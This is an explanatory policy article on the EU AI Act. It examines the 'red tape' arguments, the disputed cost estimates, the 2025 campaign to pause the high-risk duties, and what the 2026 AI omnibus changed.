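# The "red tape" case against the EU AI Act and the calls to pause it

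## What does the AI Act ask of companies, and what does it cost them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places stricter duties on companies the more risk a use of AI poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. Critics call much of it red tape. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that compliance costs and fines could deter American investment in AI. Supporters reply that the costs are modest and that the Act provides protection older laws do not.

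### Tiers and dates

The strictest tier bans a small number of practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, among others.

A company may sell a high-risk AI system only if it meets a long list of duties. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, such as marking exams, scoring borrowers or sorting job applicants. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices. AI that serves as a safety part of a product covered by these laws is also high-risk if an outside body must already check the product.

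Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and to tools that generate images, sound or text. Chatbot users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and makers of generative tools must mark the output as artificial. Most other AI carries almost no duties. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. Meyers (2025) recounts in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that legislators added these rules late in the negotiations. Developers must document the model, inform companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

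The original timetable spread all this over two and a half years. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Annex III systems and the transparency duties were to follow in August 2026. Annex I products had until August 2027, according to *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the high-risk articles. An amending law of July 2026, the AI omnibus, has since moved the high-risk dates to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I products.

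### One product, from design to sale

Suppose a company with 50 staff sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The Commission names CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. Under the Act, the company is the "provider" and the employers who use its software are "deployers". The Act exempts some Annex III tools that do only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts tools that profile people, and ranking applicants counts as profiling.

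The company has to do several kinds of work on the product itself, starting with risk management. It must work out how the software could harm applicants, for example by marking down people with career gaps, then change and retest it until the remaining risk is acceptable. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, so a tool trained on ten years of one firm's mostly male hires needs better data or a correction. (The 2021 draft was stricter because it lacked the words "as far as possible".) For human oversight, a recruiter must be able to understand a ranking and overrule it. The company must also test the software for accuracy and secure it against tampering.

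Other steps produce documents. The technical documentation is a file on the software's design, data and test results. A quality management system is a set of written procedures that set out who checks what and when. The conformity assessment is a formal check that the product meets every duty. For hiring software, the company does this check itself, without an outside body, then signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. Logging also produces records, but engineers first have to build the function. Someone can later use the records to reconstruct how the software handled an application. The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs, and tell staff and applicants that the system is in use.

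So the company faces three sorts of cost. The first is administrative burden, the cost of paperwork, which includes the file, the declaration and the registration. The second is the cost of making the product safer through better data, the override function and the tests. The third is uncertainty. The company may do everything on the list and still not know whether its bias test would satisfy a regulator, or whether the rules will change. Meyers points out that the Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, which could destroy the business case for a product after investors have paid for it.

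Critics use "red tape" to mean rules or paperwork that they think cost more than they achieve. The term lumps these costs together, although they call for different remedies. Simplification provides the same protection at lower cost, for instance by letting the company use one file for the AI Act and for data protection law. Deregulation lowers the protection, for instance by dropping the bias check. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, keeps to this distinction and calls for clearer rules and fewer overlaps. For some duties, though, it is hard to say whether removing them would be simplification or deregulation. Registration is a form for the company to fill in, but for a rejected applicant or a journalist it may be the only public evidence that the system exists.

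### Why late standards cost money

The Act leaves open how representative "sufficiently representative" is, and harmonised standards exist to fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, began writing them after the Commission requested them in May 2023. If a company follows such a standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal duty the standard covers. The main benefit is legal certainty, according to *AI standardisation*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

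CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on quality management, *prEN 18286*, breaks one legal duty into numbered clauses on identifying the legal requirements that apply, writing a quality policy, assigning roles, setting objectives and ensuring that staff are competent. An assessor can check each clause in turn. A company may instead prove compliance in its own way, but it then risks a regulator challenging its choices.

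The standards are late, and their schedule was never realistic. A European standard takes six years on average, according to an evaluation cited by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK). At that pace, work begun in May 2023 would finish in 2029, but the Annex III duties were due in August 2026. Kilian (2025) found in *Making digital regulation work* that companies would have about six months to put the standards into practice and needed at least twelve. According to a shorter OECD post of the same name, roughly 35 standards were planned, any one of which can take six to twelve months to implement.

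Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he is not a neutral observer. But after the Commission's consultations, the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) similarly concluded that missing standards, guidance and authorities had made the burden heavier than expected. In early 2026, the CV company could design its own tests and perhaps have to redo them once the standard appeared, or wait and have only a few months to do everything. Either choice would raise its costs without making applicants any safer. This is a good argument for finishing the standards or moving the date, but it has no bearing on whether the duties themselves are worth having.

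### What the estimates count

Much of the cost debate still relies on one set of forecasts, which the Commission ordered before it proposed the law. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of compliance for a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They split five planned duties into small tasks, estimated how many minutes each would take, priced the time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value.

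Robustness and accuracy cost the most (€10,733), followed by human oversight (€7,764), documents and record-keeping (€4,390), information for users (€3,627) and training data (€2,763). Record-keeping and user information together make up just over a quarter of the total. The split is rough, since even the data work includes some form-filling, but it fits Meyers's judgement that the law's real burden lies in its substantive demands and that cutting reports will relieve only part of it. In *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promises that its wider digital package will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

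The €29,277 figure could be too low or too high. Most of the experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI, and Renda and colleagues left out lawyers, consultants and the cost of reaching the market late. But the figure also includes work that a careful company does anyway. Renda and colleagues cut the estimated cost for 2025 by 36%, to €18,629, to allow for that and for learning over time. The cut assumes that existing practice could cover at most half of the cost, which nobody had measured.

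To extend their estimate from one system to the whole economy, they assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, the midpoint of the 5–15% range in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021). This gave an EU-wide cost of €347 million to €726 million in 2025, excluding outside certification.

A few months later, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted almost 20% less investment in AI. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the estimate "flawed". CEPS, the think tank behind the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk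 systems. CEPS also said that Mueller had ignored what companies already do.

The figures support CEPS. A table in the 2021 study estimates what compliance would cost if every AI system in the EU were high-risk and no company had already done any of the work. Its upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. If 10% of systems are high-risk and companies already do some of the work, the total for those five years is between €1.0 billion and €2.4 billion. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended the €31 billion figure by saying that it includes quality management systems, which the Commission had left out because it thought most AI companies already had one. But the €31.3 billion total from the table doesn't include those systems.

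Mueller was more convincing in saying that the dispute depends on how much AI counts as high-risk. In 2026 the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 628 German AI startups. Of the 559 it could place, 25.4% were high-risk, well above the Commission's range. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute labelled each startup by its riskiest product, and the startups had about four uses each. Even if a quarter of all systems were high-risk, the five-year cost would be about €6 billion at the upper end, a fifth of Mueller's figure.

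A small firm's compliance costs depend mostly on whether it already has a quality management system, so national totals mean little to it. The latest industry figures are in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* by Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE.

| Estimate for one high-risk product | Staff | Quality system already in place? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | 100 | No | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year |
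| Renda and colleagues | 100 | Yes | €117,750–174,800, then €71,400 a year |
| Renda and colleagues | 50 | No | €216,000–319,000 in the first year |
| Renda and colleagues | 50 | Yes | €159,000–202,000 in the first year |
| Mueller | "Small business" | No | Up to €400,000 |
| Bonefeld-Dahl | 50 | Not stated | €320,000–600,000, then up to €150,000 a year |

Most of the numbers in these three sources ultimately come from the same two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health-software expert at Philips, who described what a medical device company pays. Six of eleven respondents at a workshop found his figures the most realistic. Mueller's €400,000 seems to be the upper figure in the first row plus a year's upkeep. Bonefeld-Dahl cites the 2021 study for her lower figure, which matches the highest cost for a 50-person firm with no quality system. But she is writing about makers of machines and medical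 devices, and most established medical device companies have such a system. Her upper figure is the sum of three items from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, one of which, €300,000 for operations, is an annual cost and not an initial one. She also puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, which matches the 2021 study's upper figure for the entire world.

Even the third row is probably too high for the CV company. Renda and colleagues assumed that an outside body would audit the firm and review its product. The final Act requires neither for hiring software, and removing both lowers the estimate by roughly €60,000 to €88,000, based on the study's line items.

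Nobody can know yet what companies will pay to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, because those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The 2025 and 2026 figures are expectations, and the appliedAI researchers, who support a delay, describe the actual cost of compliance as uncertain. They have so far found no difference in private funding between high-risk startups and the rest, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from that.

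There is some evidence that the Act leads companies to drop AI projects, a loss that the cost estimates miss. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production line kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. It developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but gave up after looking at what the Act would require. She does not name the company, so the story is hard to check, but Renda and colleagues had already heard in 2021 from firms that might avoid regulated AI altogether. In their model, a dropped project has no compliance cost, so it lowers the estimated cost of the Act.

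## Why did Draghi and company leaders ask for a pause?

Those calling for a pause relied heavily on Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked him to report on the future of Europe's competitiveness, according to the Commission's *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness*. His report, the Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, came out on 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force. Its chapters on innovation and digital technology do not propose a delay, but others later used the economic case in them to demand one.

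### What Draghi objected to

Draghi wrote that the EU's stance towards tech companies hampers innovation, and cited "around 100 tech-focused laws and over 270 regulators". He complained that many of these laws are precautionary, meaning they set rules for companies in advance to prevent harm that may never happen. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, explains in a policy brief that American regulators, by contrast, tend to step in only once there is evidence of harm. Draghi argued that the burden favours large companies, often from outside the EU, because only they can afford to comply.

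Draghi's example from the AI Act was the compute threshold for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the model's provider then has extra duties. Draghi pointed out that some leading models had already passed the threshold. Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger, and as it gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models, whether or not they are dangerous. But the Act lets the Commission move the threshold, and the alternative is to wait until a model used by millions of people has caused harm.

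He also worried about overlap with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which member states apply in different ways. For example, the company from the last section that sells CV-ranking software may need data on disability, which the GDPR specially protects, to check whether its software marks down disabled applicants. The AI Act has an exception for such tests, but the company still has to work out how the two laws apply together.

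In the second volume of the report, Draghi described an "unavoidable trade-off" between strong safeguards set in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. In the same sentence he wanted the lighter rules to come "without lowering consumer standards", but if the trade-off is unavoidable, lighter rules must weaken some protection. Most of his remedies were modest, though: simpler rules for small firms, uniform application of the GDPR, fewer overlaps, a review of the main AI rules every three years or so, and more use of sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

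### Where the two numbers come from

The figure of 100 laws comes from a factsheet by Bruegel (2024). It lists about 115 items, but about 30 of these were still bills or plans, so just under 90 were published laws. The phrase "tech-focused" is a bigger problem. Bruegel's own *A dataset on EU legislation for the digital world* (2024) calls the measures only "relevant to digitalisation". The AI Act is one entry in a list that also covers the VAT system, merger control, toy safety and a product liability directive from 1985. The list even includes Horizon Europe, which funds research and burdens only those who apply for the money.

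The count of regulators comes from Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, and works out at about ten per country. The *Draghi competitiveness report* (2024) describes the regulators as agencies that oversee digital networks across the member states. Its second volume gives the figure in the section on telecoms, next to complaints about differing national rules on wiretapping and emergency services. A company that operates in one country will never deal with most of these regulators, but one that operates in all 27 has a real problem.

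Both numbers have been exaggerated through repetition. *Europe's TechReg Paradox*, published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, claims that nearly 100 new tech laws and more than 270 regulatory bodies emerged "over the past decade", but the dates in Bruegel's list contradict this. The counts show that EU digital law is a lot to keep track of, but they don't measure what the AI Act costs.

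### What else holds Europe back

Draghi blamed much more than regulation. In his account, EU productivity began to fall behind America's in the mid-1990s because Europe missed the first internet boom. Low investment is another major factor. Venture capitalists invested about $8 billion in AI in the EU in 2023, against $68 billion in the United States. Draghi thought this was partly because the EU market is split between 27 countries, which gives start-ups less room to grow and makes investors put less into them. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad.

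The EU also produces fewer information technology graduates than the United States, 203 per million inhabitants compared with 335. Around half of European companies call energy costs a major obstacle to investment, a share 30 percentage points higher than among American companies.

The AI Act can't have caused gaps that opened years before it became law, although companies had known about the draft since 2021. Bruegel accepted that compliance costs contribute to the lag, but argued in *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024) that Draghi had underplayed private investment and business models. Marcelin (2025) warned in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that simpler digital laws may not be enough to boost innovation.

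### The campaign of 2025

Politicians quickly took up the regulatory part of Draghi's diagnosis. In November 2024 EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Poland, which chaired the meetings of national ministers in the first half of 2025, then collected ideas for simplifying digital law. On 10 April it held a roundtable with the Commission and industry groups. The footnote on participants lists thirteen associations and alliances, including DIGITALEUROPE and the American Chamber of Commerce, but no consumer or civil rights group.

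The debate started with a suggestion in Poland's paper of 2 June, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). The suggestion, one row in a long table, was to postpone laws such as the AI Act if "compliance tools like standards are not available". Poland presented it as an idea from stakeholders, "for further analysis", but the press treated it as a proposal, as Bertuzzi (2025) did in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*. A week later, Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, explained that he wanted conditional enforcement, not a freeze. He told Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, that the conditions should also cover general-purpose models.

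According to Pinsent Masons' *Ideas to simplify EU digital rulebook put to law makers*, ministers received the paper in early June but did not discuss it. Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Czechia wanted a two-year postponement of everything not yet in force. Spain's minister replied that the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late.

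The code of practice for general-purpose models had already missed its 2 May deadline, as Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) noted. The code is a voluntary document that shows developers how to meet their duties, which were to start on 2 August.

In the last week of June, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He had told the Swedish parliament that it was "confusing" for the Act to come into force without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. Days later, a group of founders and investors repeated his words in an open letter. Signatories included leaders of Synthesia, which makes AI video software, the coding start-up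 Lovable and the scooter company Voi. They asked for a pause until there was legal clarity and cited the missing code of practice, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

The best-known letter followed on 3 July. Its organiser, the EU AI Champions Initiative, is a coalition of European companies led by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. The signatories cited Draghi and complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". They asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" for the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and for the general-purpose duties due thirty days after the letter. They said the delay would give companies reasonable time to implement the rules and give the EU time for "further simplification" of them. They accepted that AI must be regulated, so long as the rules are "simplified and practical",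 and did not ask for repeal.

Press reports differed on how many had signed, and some named the wrong companies. Kroet, in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, counted more than 40 companies, and Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* counted nearly 50 chief executives. The organisers' page later listed 58 names, six of which belong to associations or to the initiative itself. Kroet named Siemens, but the signatory was Siemens Energy, a separate company. TechDefused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* included Alphabet and Meta, which are not on the list. That mistake makes a letter from European industry look like one from American tech giants.

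Most of the signatories use AI but are not known for building it. They include Carrefour, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas and the sugar producer Südzucker. Mistral, the French developer of large language models, is one of the few with an obvious stake in the duties for general-purpose AI. Robert Kilian, who wrote about the late standards, also signed. His AI testing company would presumably benefit from the Act's duties, so his support for a delay is harder to attribute to self-interest than that of most signatories.

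The Commission at first refused a general grace period. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that officials were discussing only when to implement the code, possibly by the end of 2025. He said enforcement would start in 2026 for new general-purpose models and in 2027 for existing ones. Developers therefore had a year or more between the start of their duties and the first possible penalty. In September the member states were still divided, as Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reported.

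Draghi joined the calls for a pause on 16 September, at a conference held a year after his report, but his request was much narrower than the chief executives'. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications". He thought that the Commission's guidelines and the code, which most major developers had signed by then, had clarified who was responsible for what.

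So Draghi, whose diagnosis the chief executives had cited, saw no need for half of what they wanted. But he went further than they did in another respect, arguing that enforcement should rest on assessment after the fact, based on what models can do and the risks they have demonstrated. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their products before selling them, so applying his principle to those systems would mean rewriting the core of the law.

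### Does the argument hold up?

Those calling for a pause argue that the standards are late, that companies can't comply without them, that overlapping rules deter investment, and that a delay would lead to better rules. On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine individual experts replied in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The signatories included Amnesty International and the consumer organisation BEUC.

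Nobody disputes that the standards are late. The July signatories call industry "mainly responsible" for the delay, but offer little evidence beyond its heavy influence on the committees. Much of the blame belongs to the lawmakers. Kai Zenner, who works for the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short.

The accusation points to a real danger. If the duties start only when the standards are ready, a company that wants a later start has less reason to help finish the standards. Bertuzzi raised the same concern in June. A fixed final date for the duties to start would remove most of this danger. The premise that the code for general-purpose models was missing stopped being true on 10 July, when the Commission published it, a week after the chief executives' letter.

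Companies may comply without standards, as long as they accept the risk that a regulator will disagree with their choices. Denmark, which took over the Council presidency from Poland in July, overstated the problem when it defended a pause on the ground that they can't. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Still, the risk of going ahead without standards is serious for a firm with 50 staff, and it is the best reason for delaying the high-risk duties. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says of EU digital law in general that businesses get a definitive answer only when a regulator or a court challenges them.

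Even so, a regulator can reduce that risk without postponing the duties. Poland later proposed suspending penalties for high-risk systems for six to twelve months while authorities kept their power to supervise, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*. Companies would still have had to try to comply, but they would not have been fined during that period for misjudging what the rules required. The lawyer Eduardo Ustaran told Andrews that data protection authorities had shown similar tolerance after court rulings disrupted the rules on sending data abroad.

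The evidence is weakest on investment. Draghi's main figure in the speech is that the GDPR has raised the cost of data for EU companies by about 20% compared with American ones. This shows that an EU digital law can impose noticeable costs, so the concern is reasonable, but the figure is about a different law. The July signatories complain of an "absence of credible evidence" that deregulation is necessary or would work. They are right about the high-risk duties, which had not yet applied to anyone. A delay also wouldn't fix overlap between laws, because two laws that require similar risk assessments in 2026 will still require both in 2028 unless someone merges them.

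Virkkunen told ministers in June that discussion of a pause had "already created much uncertainty" and had made companies less willing to engage with the process. Zenner thought the deadlines were too short but feared that the discussion would make the EU look ready to give up its plans at the first sign of opposition.

Whether delay leads to better rules depends on what the EU does with the time. Draghi wanted to wait until the drawbacks were clearer, but a rule that nobody has to follow produces little evidence about its drawbacks. Sandboxes and trial runs of draft standards could provide some of that evidence. The chief executives wanted the EU to use the time to simplify the rules before companies had to obey them. They had a recent precedent for this, which the Polish paper also cited.

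In February 2025 the Commission had proposed two bills to change the EU's rules on sustainability reporting, which require companies to publish their effects on the environment and society. The first, which became law in April, postponed reporting by two years for companies due to start in 2026 or 2027. The second took much longer to negotiate. It reduced the requirements themselves, and the Commission's version would have exempted about 80% of the companies covered. Passing the postponement first spared thousands of companies from paying for reports that the EU was about to stop requiring.

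Opponents of an AI Act pause drew the opposite lesson from the sustainability package. The July signatories argue that it "significantly diluted" the laws it was meant to simplify, and they note that the European Ombudsman was investigating how the Commission had prepared it. In their view, a pause is the first step toward rewriting a law. That fear was reasonable here, because the chief executives had asked for a pause and a rewrite in the same sentence. A government that only wants to wait for standards can postpone the date without changing the duties.

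The same distinction determines how much weight to give another objection, that a delay penalises companies that prepared on time. They have already paid for compliance, while a pause lets slower competitors put off the expense for another two years. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, an employers' group that supported the delay, thought that early work would still be worthwhile. In its *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025), Adam Ack advised companies to keep mapping their AI systems and strengthening their internal governance, so as to be "best prepared when the clock starts again". That is good advice if the duties stay the same. When the date moves, a company that has already built its tests and written its files loses some interest on the money it spent, but if the EU then drops the duty, the company may have wasted all of that money.

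## What did the digital omnibus change, and how much of the pause did it grant?

The Commission delayed the high-risk duties as part of a wider campaign to cut paperwork. In February 2025 it set out to reduce companies' administrative burden by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms. On 19 November 2025 it proposed a digital package of two bills. The AI omnibus amends the AI Act, and a companion bill amends the GDPR, the cookie rules and several data and cybersecurity laws. People often call either one "the digital omnibus", but only the AI omnibus has become law (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

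The Commission's version of the companion bill would confirm that AI developers can rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that needs no consent, to train AI on personal data. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person behind it. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and kept the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise called this a step in entirely the wrong direction. As of December 2026, the Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament before the bill can become law.

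### From a moving date to a fixed one

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) made the start of the high-risk duties depend on a Commission decision that companies had enough support to comply, such as harmonised standards or the Commission's own guidelines. The Annex III duties would start six months after that decision and the Annex I duties twelve months after. If the Commission never made the decision, the Annex III duties would still start on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028.

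This would have made planning hard for the company that sells CV-ranking software. If the Commission had declared the support ready on 1 January 2027, the company's duties would have begun on 1 July, giving it six months' notice, half of what Kilian considered the minimum. The Commission could also have relied on guidelines alone, so the countdown might have begun before any standard was finished.

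The Parliament and the Council both rejected the mechanism and kept only the two final dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Annex III duties therefore moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Annex I duties moved by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies got fixed dates to plan around, and these were the latest dates the Commission had offered. Job applicants and borrowers lost the chance of earlier protection, though that chance was small because the standards were so late.

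The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May (*EU AI Act omnibus reprieve comes with new teeth*, 2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its announcement of the vote. The Council approved it on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

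The Commission could have avoided finishing so close to the deadline. Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act in the Parliament, pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that a separate "quick fix" to the dates could have passed within a couple of months. The EU had done this with sustainability reporting. By putting the delay and the other amendments in one bill, the Commission left companies unsure for more than five months whether to prepare for August 2026.

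Caroli also thought the standards received too much blame in the debate. Companies can legally comply without them, but nobody can enforce the Act in a country that has not appointed its authorities. Many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to appoint them, as Hanane Taidi, head of an association of testing companies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). National governments thus helped cause the problem they later cited as a reason for delay.

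### What changed besides the dates

The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), differs from the Commission's proposal on several points.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | No duty on companies; governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
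| Annex III systems that the provider judges exempt | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Sensitive personal data for bias tests | Allowed where "necessary" | Allowed where "strictly necessary" |
| Marking of AI output, for tools on the market before 2 August 2026 | Due by 2 February 2027 | Due by 2 December 2026 |
| "Nudifier" and child-abuse imagery tools | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
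| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law takes over the requirements |

Lawmakers were stricter than the Commission on every point except machinery, but they still weakened some of the original Act. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now have to take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, which is easier to do and makes it harder for a regulator to find that they have failed. This duty was already in force, unlike the high-risk duties, so the change reduces it rather than delaying it.

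Registration matters most when a provider decides for itself that its Annex III tool is exempt, because the entry in the EU database lets outsiders question that decision. The provider must still register, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the tool. Regulators can ask for the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected applicant has no such right under the Act.

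The new rule on bias data deals with one of the overlaps Draghi complained about. The original Act's exception for using sensitive data to test for bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new rule also covers providers of other AI systems and deployers, such as employers. Anyone relying on it must show that other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The rule doesn't require anyone to run the tests. Lawmakers placed it outside the postponed chapter, so the CV company can already use sensitive data to prepare for 2027.

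The final omnibus kept the proposed relief for smaller firms almost unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new category, the "small mid-cap", for companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies can use a shorter form for technical documentation and face a lower cap on fines.

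For the CV company, the rules on quality management matter more. Previously, only firms with fewer than ten staff could use a simplified system, but now any small or medium-sized firm without partner or linked companies can. Renda and colleagues estimated that lacking a quality system added €57,000 to €117,000 to the first-year costs of a firm with 50 staff. The firm won't save all of that under the omnibus, because it still needs a system, and the saving depends on guidelines that the Commission has to write.

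The omnibus makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, the only supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions such as critical infrastructure. It also gives the office supervision of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. This simplifies supervision for a developer that offers a chatbot based on its own model, because it can deal with one office instead of authorities in 27 countries.

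The European Commission had wanted to define the Office's powers later, in secondary rules, but lawmakers wrote them into the Act. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to AI systems and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, of whom 15 could come from existing teams. The law provides for the Office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the budget process.

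The two new bans cover tools that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and tools that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it designs a tool for either purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from a tool that lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator with effective filters remains legal. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a tool for a banned purpose.

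### Why did machinery get its own route?

Annex I of the AI Act has two lists of product laws. For products covered by the first list, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products covered by the second list, such as cars and aircraft, the EU writes similar requirements into the product law instead. The omnibus moved machinery from the first list to the second, so that a manufacturer can follow one law instead of two. Parliament wanted to move every product law on the first list, including the one on medical devices, but the final deal moved only machinery.

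The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission has approved standards under that regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. This might help the manufacturer from the first section that gave up on an AI camera for its safety barriers. It would no longer have to work out how two laws fit together, although it can't yet read the requirements it would have to meet.

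Trade unions object to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. They fear that the Commission will carry over a "watered-down version" of the safeguards, and they argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. They add that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

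Their claim that the change leaves safeguards in limbo until 2028 is only partly right. The AI Act's duties for machinery had never applied, and under the new timetable they would not have started before August 2028 anyway. The greater risk comes after that date, because machinery will have no AI-specific duties if the Commission misses its deadline. If machinery had stayed on the first list, the duties would have begun automatically.

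The worry about weaker safeguards has some basis in the text. The omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the requirements for the product itself and those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It does not mention the AI Act's duties for deployers, such as an employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. The omnibus doesn't require the Commission to include a similar duty, though the Commission may choose to, or labour laws may cover it.

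### How much of the letter did companies get?

In a July 2025 letter, the chief executives asked for a two-year pause of the high-risk duties due in August 2026. The digital omnibus granted 16 months, two-thirds of what they requested. It also gave makers of Annex I products an extra year, which the letter had not asked for.

Some companies get more than a 16-month delay. The high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date, unless its design later changes significantly. One lawful sale protects every later copy of the same model. By postponing the starting date, lawmakers also postponed this cut-off. If the CV company sells its first copy in November 2027 and never makes a significant change, it may never have to meet the duties for private employers. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. Companies that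 keep redesigning their software will lose the exemption sooner, but the rule still gives them a reason to launch early and change little.

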